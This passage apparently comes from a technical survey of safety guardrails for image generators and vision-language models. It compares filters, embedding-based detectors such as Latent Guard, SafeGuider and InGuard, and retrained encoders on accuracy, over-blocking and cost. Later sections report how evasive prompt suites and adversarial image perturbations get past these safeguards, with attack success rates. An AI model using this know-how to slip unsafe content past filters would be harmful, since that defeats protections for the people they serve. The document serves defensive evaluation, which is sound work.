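Real posts are even harder to filter. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky and labelled them under the network's rules. They judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts unsafe. They then tested two guard models on that sample, along with the general models the guard models were built from.

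| Model | Policy | Posts flagged (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | its own | 11.5 | 9 | 42 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | Bluesky's | 6.7 | 30 | 83 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2 | 7 | 96 |
| Mistral (general) | Bluesky's | 9.7 | 22 | 88 |

Shieldstral flagged a third of all posts, and 93% of those were harmless. Its training questions mostly concern one harm at a time, while Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long, so the difference in format may partly explain the false positives. A higher threshold might also reduce them. The recall figures are imprecise because the sample has fewer than 30 unsafe posts, but the over-blocking is far too large to be due to chance.

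Both guard models did worse than the general models they came from. Safety training had made Llama Guard 4 less able to follow someone else's rules, and giving it those rules made up only part of the difference. Even the best model in the study, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, so almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless.

### What an update can fix, and what it costs

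Rewriting the policy is the easiest update, and it can help when the model can identify what is in a picture but not that it breaks a rule. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to a list of harms roughly halved the share of posts that general models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The longer policy slowed one open model from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

On FVH-Bench, Zhu and colleagues replaced their general policy with separate checks for five harmful uses, such as fabricating evidence. A picture counts as unsafe if it meets three conditions for any one use and no exception applies. Without retraining, recall rose from 49.8% to 80.4% for Qwen3-VL and from 62.6% to 90.8% for GPT-5.4, still with no false positives. The method averages 1.57 model calls per picture. The team designed both the checks and the benchmark around these five uses, so the gain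 may be smaller on other data.

Rewriting a policy only helps if the filter can use it. NudeNet and Q16 don't read policies. LlavaGuard does, but Xu and colleagues found that it scored 0% on two outside datasets, showing weapons and hanging, and they suggest that its training may have made it worse at handling unfamiliar categories. They also gave SafeVision written rules and four text examples for each of eight new categories, and it did about as well as general models. The test was easier than it sounds, because two of the "new" categories were guns and cocaine, and the training data already had a category for weapons and substance abuse. The smaller version of SafeVision, with 2 billion parameters, tended to keep using its old categories regardless of the policy.

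A better policy also can't make a model recognise something it doesn't know. Qu and colleagues told GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, that hateful symbols were unsafe, and it still missed some neo-Nazi tattoos. To write a better policy for PLACES, someone would first have to learn the local norms. Rastogi and colleagues tested only ShieldGemma 2's default policy, so it is unknown how much adding those norms would help.

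Retraining a filter can fix recognition failures if the new examples are varied enough. Qu and colleagues trained several filters on four fifths of UnsafeBench, about 8,000 labelled images, and tested them on the remainder and on five outside datasets. A simple classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings had the best F1 on the remainder, 85.9%, but averaged only 75.2% on the outside data. A fine-tuned LLaVA scored 84.4% on the remainder and averaged 83.6% on the outside data. On an outside set of generated images, this training was enough for LLaVA, a small open model, to outperform the much larger GPT-4V, 67.5% to 57.7%.

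Leng and colleagues show that detectors of fake images generalise poorly when their training data has too little variety. A detector trained only on fakes from Janus was nearly perfect on Janus images but poor on those from other generators. Training on fakes from all seven generators brought accuracy above 90% for each. A safety filter could have the same problem if its operator retrains it on images from only one generator.

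Updating an encoder can take very little computing, as with DES. Most of the work is in the data and the testing:

| Update | New material | What the operator must retest |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a filter's policy | new rules and some labelled cases to check them | the filter |
| Retrain a filter | labelled safe and unsafe examples | the filter |
| Retrain an encoder | examples of the new harm, with safe partners for methods like Safe-CLIP | safety and ordinary performance in every system that uses the encoder |

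An encoder update can also undo earlier gains, as extending SAGE's training to violence and illegal activity did. Each encoder variant needs its own retraining, and a search engine that adopts a new image encoder must recompute the embeddings for its whole collection. A failed filter update blocks the wrong things until the operator restores the old version, but it doesn't change the model's own embeddings or pictures.

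## Reading or adjusting embeddings without retraining the model

An input filter usually needs its own encoder, even though the image generator already encodes the prompt. Several methods instead reuse the embeddings that the generator computes. They don't change its weights, so they avoid the damage that retraining an encoder does to performance on ordinary tasks, and most add only a small network. All of them detect harm, and some also correct it. Most leave requests that look harmless unchanged. However, each method depends on a particular encoder, and they still make mistakes on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

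### Latent Guard: a list of blocked concepts

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) looks for blocked concepts, such as murder, in a prompt's embedding. A search for the word "murder" would miss prompts that describe a murder scene in other words.

CLIP's own embeddings are not good enough for this, because everything else in the prompt affects them too. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer on top of the frozen text encoder. For each blocked concept $c$, the layer weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept. With "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to "murdered". This gives a version of the prompt's embedding specific to the concept, $h_{p,c}$. The system blocks the prompt if this embedding is close enough to the concept's own embedding, $h_c$, for any concept on the list:

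$$1-\cos(h_c,h_{p,c})<\gamma.$$

Prompts that pass go to the generator unchanged.

A language model wrote the layer's training prompts, which were based on 578 harmful concepts, and a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls each unsafe prompt towards its concept and pushes the harmless version away from it. Operators can then add concepts to the list without retraining. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

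| Method | Training concepts, named | Training concepts, synonyms | New concepts, named | New concepts, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 86.8 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
| Word list | 80.5 | 54.9 | 89.5 | 48.2 |
| Language model asked directly | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 75.7 |

Latent Guard does as well on new concepts as on old ones, and its advantage over a word list is that it recognises synonyms. It does less well on prompts from other sources, with an accuracy of 79.4% on one outside dataset and 70.1% on a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless COCO captions, even though Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold $\gamma$ to each dataset. With half the concepts removed from the list, accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%, so someone has to think of a harm before Latent Guard can block it. The check takes little computation, as the layer has 1.3 million parameters and compares a prompt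 with all 578 concepts in about a millisecond.

### The SafeCLIP detector: LLaVA's unused image summary

*Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for photographs. Its detector, SafeCLIP, is unrelated to Safe-CLIP, the retrained encoder.

Besides the grid of features that LLaVA uses, CLIP's image encoder produces one summary token for the whole image, which LLaVA discards. The detector compares this token directly with text, as CLIP's training did. It has five descriptions for each of eight categories: neutral images, pornography, blood, guns, knives, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. If $s_c^k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and description $k$ of category $c$, the category's score is

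$$p_c=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{e^{100\,s_c^k}}{\sum_{c'}e^{100\,s_{c'}^k}}.$$

The detector flags the image if any harmful category scores above 0.6. The factor of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01, so if only two categories are close, a lead of 0.004 in cosine similarity is enough to reach 0.6.

When the detector flags an image, the software puts an instruction before the user's question telling LLaVA to check the image for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. Otherwise the question is unchanged.

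Without protection, LLaVA-1.5 described almost every harmful image. With the detector, it refused about 67% of them, from 55.5% for alcohol to 87.2% for pornography. The false positive rate on neutral images was 3.2%. Using LlavaGuard as a separate filter gave a refusal rate of 49.1% and a false positive rate of 3.4%.

The system's ability to tell harmful images from neutral ones comes almost entirely from the embedding comparison. When Zhao and colleagues added the instruction to every request, LLaVA refused 84.9% of the harmful images but also 86.7% of the neutral ones. LLaVA can ignore the instruction, which may explain why the system refused only 55.5% of alcohol images although the detector classified 97.9% of them correctly. Returning a fixed refusal instead would avoid this problem, but the system would then refuse every false positive.

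Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5 still scored 61.2 on ScienceQA and 29.2 on MM-Vet, two benchmarks of questions about images. Requests with neutral images took 7.2% longer, compared with up to 500% for LlavaGuard. However, the neutral images probably include few difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues point out that a knife can also appear in a picture of a man cooking dinner. The false positive rate on everyday images is weak evidence of how often the system would refuse to describe pictures like that.

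The choice of descriptions also matters. Using ten per category instead of five lowered accuracy on pornography from 98.6% to 77.9%. A small classifier trained on the same summary token had a slightly better average over the eight categories (88.7% against 86.4%), but it needs labelled images for every category, while the detector needs only a few sentences.

### SafeGuider: editing only the flagged prompts

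SafeGuider, from Qi and colleagues, detects and repairs unsafe prompts. It uses the embedding of the token that marks the end of each prompt, because in CLIP's text encoder this token combines information from all the other tokens. A three-layer network converts the 768-dimensional embedding into a safety score between 0 and 1, and prompts that score above 0.5 go to the generator unchanged.

For the rest, SafeGuider deletes words, looking for a shortened prompt with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose embedding still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. It first removes each token in turn to see how much the safety score improves, then tries combinations of deletions, keeping the six best candidates at each step. For example, "A bloody street fight" might become "a street".

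SafeGuider flagged 94.5% of I2P's sexual prompts and 98.6% of its other prompts. On the sexual prompts, editing removed 83.3% of the nudity NudeNet had found. SafeGuider wrongly flagged only 0.15% of COCO captions and 0.70% of captions from another collection, and even these produced a picture instead of a refusal. Its CLIPScore on COCO captions was 28.41, the same as the unmodified model's. *PromptSafe* (2025), which tests a competing method, reports a small loss for SafeGuider, from 26.56 to 26.27. The average loss has to be small on any measure, because more than 99% of harmless prompts go through unchanged.

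The very low false positive rates may not hold for real users. The harmless training examples were captions, while the unsafe ones were mostly prompts written for image generators, with phrases like "digital illustration". The classifier may have partly learned to tell the two styles apart. Both tests of false positives also used captions, so they would not reveal this. Harmless prompts from a public gallery such as Lexica would be a better test.

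Qi and colleagues also report that deleting words raised the average time per prompt from 65 to 77 seconds on their hardware, mostly because of the search. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) likewise uses a small classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings and sends benign prompts to the unmodified generator. For other prompts, it looks for the unsafe part of the generated picture instead of editing the prompt.

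### SafePatch: a correction that always runs

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, do without a detector. Their module, SafePatch, runs next to a frozen Stable Diffusion model and adds a correction to its noise estimate at each step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,c_p)+S(z_t,c_p,s).$$

SafePatch's module $S$ takes as input the unfinished picture $z_t$, the prompt's embeddings $c_p$ and the embedding $s$ of an instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". $S$ starts as a copy of the first half of the U-Net, and SafePatch trains only this copy. Like safety guidance, SafePatch changes the sampling, but it learns its correction from examples.

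Each training example pairs an unsafe prompt with a picture that shows the same scene without the unsafe content. The module learns the correction that leads from the prompt to that picture. It also trains on ordinary captioned photographs, so that it learns to add nothing when the prompt is harmless. SafePatch sends every harmless prompt through the module, whereas SafeGuider normally lets harmless prompts skip the correction. With SafePatch, a harmless prompt's picture therefore stays the same only if the module has learned to add nothing.

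SafePatch reduced the harmful rate on I2P from 27% to 7%, compared with 12% for safety guidance in the same tests. On COCO captions it scored about the same as the unmodified model, with a CLIPScore of 31.46 against 31.28 and an FID of 24.9 against 25.2. Meng and colleagues conclude that SafePatch protects the model without a noticeable loss of quality. But Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues showed that CLIPScore and FID can miss lost detail, and SafePatch has no published TIFA score. It also runs a second network on every request, and Meng and colleagues say the added computation may be too much for services that need fast responses.

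### InGuard: guardrails inside and outside the generator

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, provides the most direct comparison between these methods and ordinary filters. The team built one guardrail that works inside the generator and another that works outside it, and tested both on five open image generators.

The inner guardrail, InGuard, has three stages. First, a small classifier uses the average of the prompt's token embeddings to grade the prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore, and to check for five copyrighted characters, including SpongeBob and Doraemon. InGuard blocks the most severe prompts, leaves harmless ones unchanged and sends those in between to the second stage.

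The second stage suppresses the unsafe part of the embeddings. If the columns of a matrix $C$ are the embeddings of unwanted concepts, such as "Blood" and "Corpse", then

$$P=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

extracts the part of any embedding that lies along those concepts, and subtracting that part removes it. To find the tokens responsible, InGuard replaces each token in turn and encodes the prompt again. If the new embedding lies further outside the unwanted concepts than average, the replaced token probably carried some of the harm. InGuard then mixes the token's original embedding $p_i$ with a cleaned version $\hat p_i$:

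$$\tilde p_i=(1-\gamma_i)\,p_i+\gamma_i\,\hat p_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the token looks more suspicious. As a simplified example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the unwanted concept lies along the first. A token at $(3,4)$ has the cleaned version $(0,4)$, and with $\gamma_i=0.5$ it moves to $(1.5,4)$.

The third stage checks the picture about halfway through generation. At each step, these generators predict a direction $v$ from the current state $x_t$ towards the finished picture. With time $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished), this gives an early estimate of the result:

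$$\hat x=x_t+(1-t)\,v.$$

A classifier judges the estimate and stops generation if it looks unsafe. This check applies to harmless requests too.

The outer guardrail consists of a text classifier built on mE5, a multilingual text encoder, and an image classifier that checks the finished image. InGuard's midway detector has the same architecture as this image classifier, and both were fine-tuned on a pool of 50,000 examples. The midway detector was also trained further to adapt it to the generator's compressed image format.

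### Equal safety, fewer disturbed requests

The test set has 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese. A vision-language model wrote most of them from real pictures. Pornography, gore and the copyrighted characters each account for more than 2,000 prompts. The rest are harmless, though some are borderline, such as a description of a blue robot that resembles Doraemon.

The safety rate is the share of all requests that end in a safe picture or a block. The disturbance rate covers only requests where both the prompt and the picture generated without the guardrail are safe. It is the share of these requests where the guardrail blocks the request or changes the picture so that it no longer matches the prompt.

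| Generator | Safety: no guardrail | Safety: outer | Safety: InGuard | Disturbance: outer | Disturbance: InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

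The two guardrails are about equally safe, and only the difference on FLUX.2 is clearly too large to be chance. But InGuard disturbs 57% to 74% fewer harmless requests.

The next table shows how each stage performed. For comparison, the mE5 classifier wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts. SAFREE is an earlier method that also removes unwanted concepts from embeddings.

| Generator | Harmless prompts flagged | Unsafe pictures made safe: SAFREE | Unsafe pictures made safe: InGuard | Steps avoided when stopped midway |
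|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 6.6% | 49.2% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.0% | 46.7% | 55.9% | 50% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 4.9% | 21.4% | 29.9% | 50% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 4.9% | 58.2% | 67.6% | 50% |
| InternVL-U | 3.8% | 29.2% | 54.1% | 55% |

Suppressing embeddings is not reliable enough to use alone. On HunyuanImage, about 70% of the unsafe pictures it was meant to fix stayed unsafe, and a later check had to catch them. When that check catches a picture, the user gets no image, as with an ordinary filter.

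### How fair the comparison is

InGuard adds about 100 million parameters to the generator, compared with 371 million for the outer guardrail, because it reuses the prompt encoding that the generator has to compute anyway. The two text classifiers therefore use very different encoders. The outer guardrail's encoder, mE5, has 278 million parameters, while four of the five generators use text encoders with 4 to 8 billion. An outer classifier with an equally large encoder might be just as accurate, though it would need much more compute. Wang and colleagues did not test one or include guard models such as Shieldstral.

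The two guardrails also respond differently to the same grade. The outer one blocks pornography from grade 3 and gore from grade 2. InGuard blocks pornography only at grade 5, and gore at grade 2, 4 or 5 depending on the generator, and adjusts the embeddings of milder prompts. This difference probably explains much of InGuard's lower disturbance rate. When both classifiers used the same thresholds, reading the generator's own embeddings reduced false alarms on harmless prompts by 1.5 to 4.2 points, which is less than the 5.8 to 7.3 point difference in disturbance rates. An outer classifier could also send milder prompts to be adjusted instead of blocking them, but the team did not try that combination.

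The disturbance rate leaves out the many requests whose prompts are risky but would still have produced a safe picture. For example, a prompt that mentions lingerie counts as risky even if the picture is acceptable. The prompt classifiers on both sides flagged between 35% and 47% of all requests that would have produced a safe picture, and most of these had prompts labelled risky. Leaving them out makes both guardrails look better. It may also explain why InGuard's midway detector has a higher disturbance rate when tested by itself (5.5% to 9.4%) than the whole system that contains it.

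Both guardrails were tested on prompts from the same process that produced their training data, so the results don't show how either would do on prompts from other sources. The test set also doesn't cover hate or self-harm. A single model, Qwen3.7-Plus, produced the labels. Wang and colleagues checked about 1,000 labelled pictures and found more than 98% correct, but an error rate of 1% or 2% would be about as large as the share of unsafe pictures that got past the guardrails.

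The computing savings are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues counted denoising steps but did not measure the total time. Stopping midway skips at least half of the steps, and the midway detector's F1 is only 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of the image classifier. But this saves nothing on requests that pass the check, and the second stage has to encode a flagged prompt again for every token it replaces. A flagged prompt of 60 tokens needs about 60 extra passes through an encoder with billions of parameters.

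### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Removing unsafe directions from an embedding works well only if those directions encode little else. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested this on a frozen text encoder with 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories. They estimated that the terms effectively spread over about 22 directions for a single category and 187 for all seven together, close to the total of 210 terms. Removing a few directions therefore misses much of the harm, while removing more increasingly distorts harmless terms with related meanings. Directions fitted to six categories also covered the seventh much less well.

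Detection has a similar problem. A simple linear classifier on the same embeddings caught 94.5% of unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms about subjects such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts. The experiment used short terms, and full prompts would give a classifier more context. InGuard reduces the distortion by removing only the concepts for the categories it has flagged. Park and colleagues propose going further by moving each unsafe token towards a matching harmless meaning and leaving the other tokens alone.

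Larger encoders may not solve this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests linear classifiers on the internal numbers of language models, which many newer image generators use to encode text. At their default threshold, these classifiers would block about a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The chance that they scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one fell from 88% to 93% on the dataset used for training to between 67% and 84% on a dataset by other authors. A classifier that used only the words scored 73% and 64% on the two datasets, so the internal numbers add information, but their advantage shrinks on unfamiliar prompts.

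### When the encoder changes

An embedding classifier works only with the encoder it was built for, because another encoder converts the same prompt into different numbers. Embeddings can also differ in size, with 768 numbers per token from Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder and 4,096 from T5-XXL. Qi and colleagues could reuse SafeGuider's classifier for the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1 but had to train a new one for the T5 encoder in the same generator.

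How much work a change takes depends on the method:

| Method | What a new model requires |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | retraining the added layer, which took about 30 minutes; the list of concepts stays the same |
| SafeCLIP detector | encoding the descriptions again, if the new image encoder has a matching text encoder |
| SafeGuider | new embeddings of the training prompts and a new classifier |
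| SafePatch | a new module for each generator |
| InGuard | a new prompt classifier and midway detector, with new thresholds |

InGuard's midway detector takes the most computing time to replace, because its training examples have to come from the new generator. Wang and colleagues needed 5 to 28 seconds to produce each one, so 50,000 would take roughly 3 to 16 days on one processor. The outer guardrail's text classifier, by contrast, worked with all five generators.

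A small change to a model may not require a new classifier. In the tests on language models, linear classifiers trained on a base model also worked on distilled versions, which are trained to imitate another model's output. But an operator can't assume that an old classifier will still work. If a new encoder produces embeddings of the same length as the old one, the classifier will keep running and may give wrong scores without any error message. Replacing CLIP with Safe-CLIP, for example, would probably make both the SafeCLIP detector and Stable Diffusion's safety checker miss much of the harmful content.

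These methods also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that offer a model only through an API rarely provide. For these models, Qi and colleagues suggest encoding the prompts with a separate copy of CLIP. SafeGuider would then work with any generator that accepts text, but as an ordinary input filter with its own encoder.

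## Robustness to inputs built to defeat the safeguard

Most of the tests described so far use prompts and pictures that were not designed to get past a safeguard, so they don't measure how well it works against users who try to evade it. SafeR-CLIP, for example, produces less nudity than Safe-CLIP on ordinary sexual prompts but more on one set of evasive prompts.

### Evasive prompts and lost detail

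Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues compared nine safety methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using five sets of prompts. Other researchers built four of the sets (MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) to get nudity past safeguards. The fifth is I2P's sexual prompts, which come from real users. An attack succeeds if NudeNet finds nudity in the picture. The table gives each method's attack success rates in per cent, their average over all five sets, and its TIFA score.

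| Method | I2P, sexual | Ring-A-Bell | Average | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 34.3 | 98.1 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| Safety guidance (medium) | 20.8 | 98.1 | 59.8 | 73.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | 24.0 | 65.4 | 38.1 | 60.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 17.9 | 73.8 | 35.1 | 60.7 |
| RECE | 6.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 74.8 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 62.6 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 69.9 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
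| DES | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 63.1 |

SAGE's results suggest that robustness doesn't require a large loss of utility, contrary to a common belief. AdvUnlearn has the lowest attack success rate, but its TIFA score is 13.2 points below the unmodified model's. SAGE, which adds losses to DES that keep harmless prompts apart, is almost as robust and scores only 0.9 points below the unmodified model. Most of the remaining gap in robustness comes from Ring-A-Bell, where SAGE's 2.8% attack success rate amounts to three prompts out of 107.

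Losing utility doesn't guarantee robustness either. Safe-CLIP has the lowest TIFA score in the table, yet more than a third of attacks on it succeed. Across the nine methods, attack success and TIFA score are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), so the more robust methods don't tend to have lower TIFA scores.

There is a small trade-off among versions of the same method. Adding SAGE's losses to DES, separately or together, restores detail but lets slightly more attacks through. The neighbour loss alone restores the most, 4.4 TIFA points, and raises the attack success rate only from 1.0% to 1.7%. The trade-off is therefore in the expected direction but smaller than expected, at least for nudity on this model.

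SAGE does less well on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where its average attack success rate is 12.2%, with 30.8% on Ring-A-Bell. It also loses more detail on that model. Someone has to name the unwanted concept before SAGE is trained, so these figures don't cover harms that nobody named.

Even with a success rate of 1.2% per prompt, a determined user could defeat the safeguard by trying many prompts. If 50 prompts each had an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1-0.988^{50}$, or about 45%.

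### Why AdvUnlearn loses so much

AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder based on the U-Net's noise estimates. For an unsafe prompt, it trains the encoder until the estimate is close to the one the U-Net makes with no prompt. For a safe prompt, it tries to keep the estimate unchanged. It also uses adversarial training. At each stage, it searches for inputs that still bring the unwanted content back and trains the encoder on them.

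Hu and colleagues, who made SafeText, blame the first part for the damage. They argue that the loss was designed for changing a generator, and that using it on an encoder still disrupts the whole process of generating an image. The comparison with DES partly supports them. DES has no adversarial training and is nearly as robust, so AdvUnlearn's loss of detail can't simply be a result of its low attack success rate. The damage is large on counting questions, where AdvUnlearn scores 44.5 on TIFA and the unmodified model scores 63.6. However, nobody has trained AdvUnlearn with and without the adversarial part and compared the TIFA scores, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

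### ShieldCLIP's tests, and another disagreement about Safe-CLIP

Poppi and colleagues tested ShieldCLIP, which redirects only the captions and images labelled unsafe, on three of the same sources and on unsafe captions from ViSU. ViSU's captions are explicit but not evasive. The table gives the rates of harmful images with Stable Diffusion v1.4. In each cell, the first figure comes from NudeNet and Q16 and the second from LlavaGuard.

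| Encoder | ViSU | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 24.6 / 21.1 | 40.0 / 70.7 | 41.7 / 64.2 | 62.5 / 67.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 4.1 / 1.5 | 11.7 / 12.2 | 8.0 / 7.3 | 21.3 / 22.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 6.9 / 2.7 | 12.7 / 4.4 | 8.1 / 2.4 | 25.0 / 18.8 |
| DES | 1.8 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 3.3 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 7.5 |
| ShieldCLIP | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.1 / 0.6 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 1.3 |

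ShieldCLIP does about as well as DES by the first measure and usually better by the second. The largest difference is on Ring-A-Bell, where LlavaGuard flags 7.5% of DES's pictures and 1.3% of ShieldCLIP's. All the Ring-A-Bell rates match whole numbers of pictures out of 80, so DES probably had six pictures flagged and ShieldCLIP one. On Stable Diffusion XL, the gap is too large to be chance. DES's harmful rate on Ring-A-Bell is 36.3% by NudeNet and Q16, and ShieldCLIP's is 3.7%. But one of DES's two encoders for that model covers only sexual content, which may have weakened DES.

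Safe-CLIP looks much more robust here than in the tests by Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues. Its rate of harmful pictures is 21.3% instead of 65.4% on Ring-A-Bell, and 8.0% instead of 25.2% on MMA-Diffusion. The two teams' earlier disagreements about Safe-CLIP probably came from testing different copies of the encoder, but this one seems to have another cause, because SafeR-CLIP's results differ just as much. On Ring-A-Bell, Safe-CLIP leaves 34% of the unmodified model's harmful pictures here and 67% in the other tests, while SafeR-CLIP leaves 40% and 75%. The unmodified model's rate also differs, at 62.5% here and 98.1% in the other tests. The teams must have used different selections of prompts or counted harm differently, so their absolute rates can't be compared. In both papers, though, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP are far less robust than DES on this model.

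### Prompts aimed at the protected model

Most of these tests use fixed prompts that earlier researchers designed to attack other models. A retrained encoder gives such a prompt a different embedding, so the prompt may fail only because it was designed for a different encoder. An attacker who can test prompts on the protected model itself is harder to defend against.

Hu and colleagues included one attack that adapts to each model. They measured how much of the nudity each safety method removes, compared with the unmodified model.

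| Method | Adapted to the model (SneakyPrompt) | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeText | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.5% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| MACE | 86.6% | 95.5% | 90.2% |
| ESD | 79.2% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

The adapted attack was the most successful of the three against both retrained encoders. The attacks also differ in other ways, but this result suggests that fixed prompts make retrained encoders look somewhat safer than they are.

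Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues also ran a test meant to represent an attacker with full access to the model. The attack used 310 prompts with two pictures each, and three classifiers judged the results. Depending on the classifier, 84.5% to 95.5% of attacks succeeded against the unmodified model, 2.6% to 6.8% against AdvUnlearn and 1.3% to 2.3% against SAGE. The researchers don't say whether they rebuilt the prompts for each protected encoder. If they didn't, this is another test with prompts aimed at the original model.

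### Encoders that resist small changes to an image

Pictures can be evasive too. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet CLIP gives it a completely different embedding. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder to resist this. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\sum_{i}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\bigl\lVert\mathcal V(x_i+\delta)-\mathcal V_0(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

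Here $x_i$ is an ordinary image, $\delta$ is a change to its pixels, and $\mathcal V_0$ is the original encoder. The condition under the maximum limits how far any colour value may move. With $\varepsilon=2/255$, each can change by at most 2 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The preservation loss is applied to the worst nearby version of each image, so training alternates between searching for the small change that moves the embedding furthest and adjusting the weights to bring that embedding back to where the original encoder put the unaltered image.

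The next table shows average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains the encoder to classify altered ImageNet pictures correctly, instead of preserving their embeddings.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
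| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE gains robustness but loses accuracy on unaltered images, by 6.1 points at the smaller setting and 12.0 at the larger one. Almost half of the 6.1-point loss comes from one dataset of satellite images, where accuracy falls from 62.6% to 25.4%. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes lower accuracy on unaltered images as a common result of adversarial training.

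Later work has tried to make models robust with less loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on altered web images with their captions and penalises large shifts in the embeddings to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports better accuracy than earlier methods on both altered and unaltered images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's objective to the text encoder, changing characters instead of pixels. This training raised accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 44.7% to 60.1% when one character was changed, while accuracy on unaltered stories fell only slightly, from 74.4% to 73.9%.

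The largest improvement comes from training at a much larger scale. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA an image encoder trained on web-scale data of altered images and their captions. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, and answers by accuracy. The attacks changed the images by up to 8/255.

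| LLaVA's image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

The large-scale encoder beats FARE on every measure, so some of FARE's loss on ordinary images was avoidable. Malik and colleagues argue that FARE is limited because it must keep its embeddings close to CLIP's. Without that restriction the encoder can become more robust, but it no longer fits into an existing LLaVA, so they had to train LLaVA's projection and language model to work with it.

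They also tried adding random noise to each image before LLaVA encodes it, which takes less compute than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. With the original CLIP encoder, this raised scores on attacked images to about the level of the robust models and had little effect on scores on ordinary images. It still helped against an attacker who expected noise, but not against one who could adapt fully to the defence.

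### Resisting changes is different from ignoring harm

FARE's objective has no term for harm. Given a slightly altered photograph of a bloody street fight, a FARE encoder should produce the embedding of the original photograph, which still represents the blood. Safe-CLIP should embed the original photograph as people in a street, but its losses don't train it to produce the same result after someone has altered the photograph.

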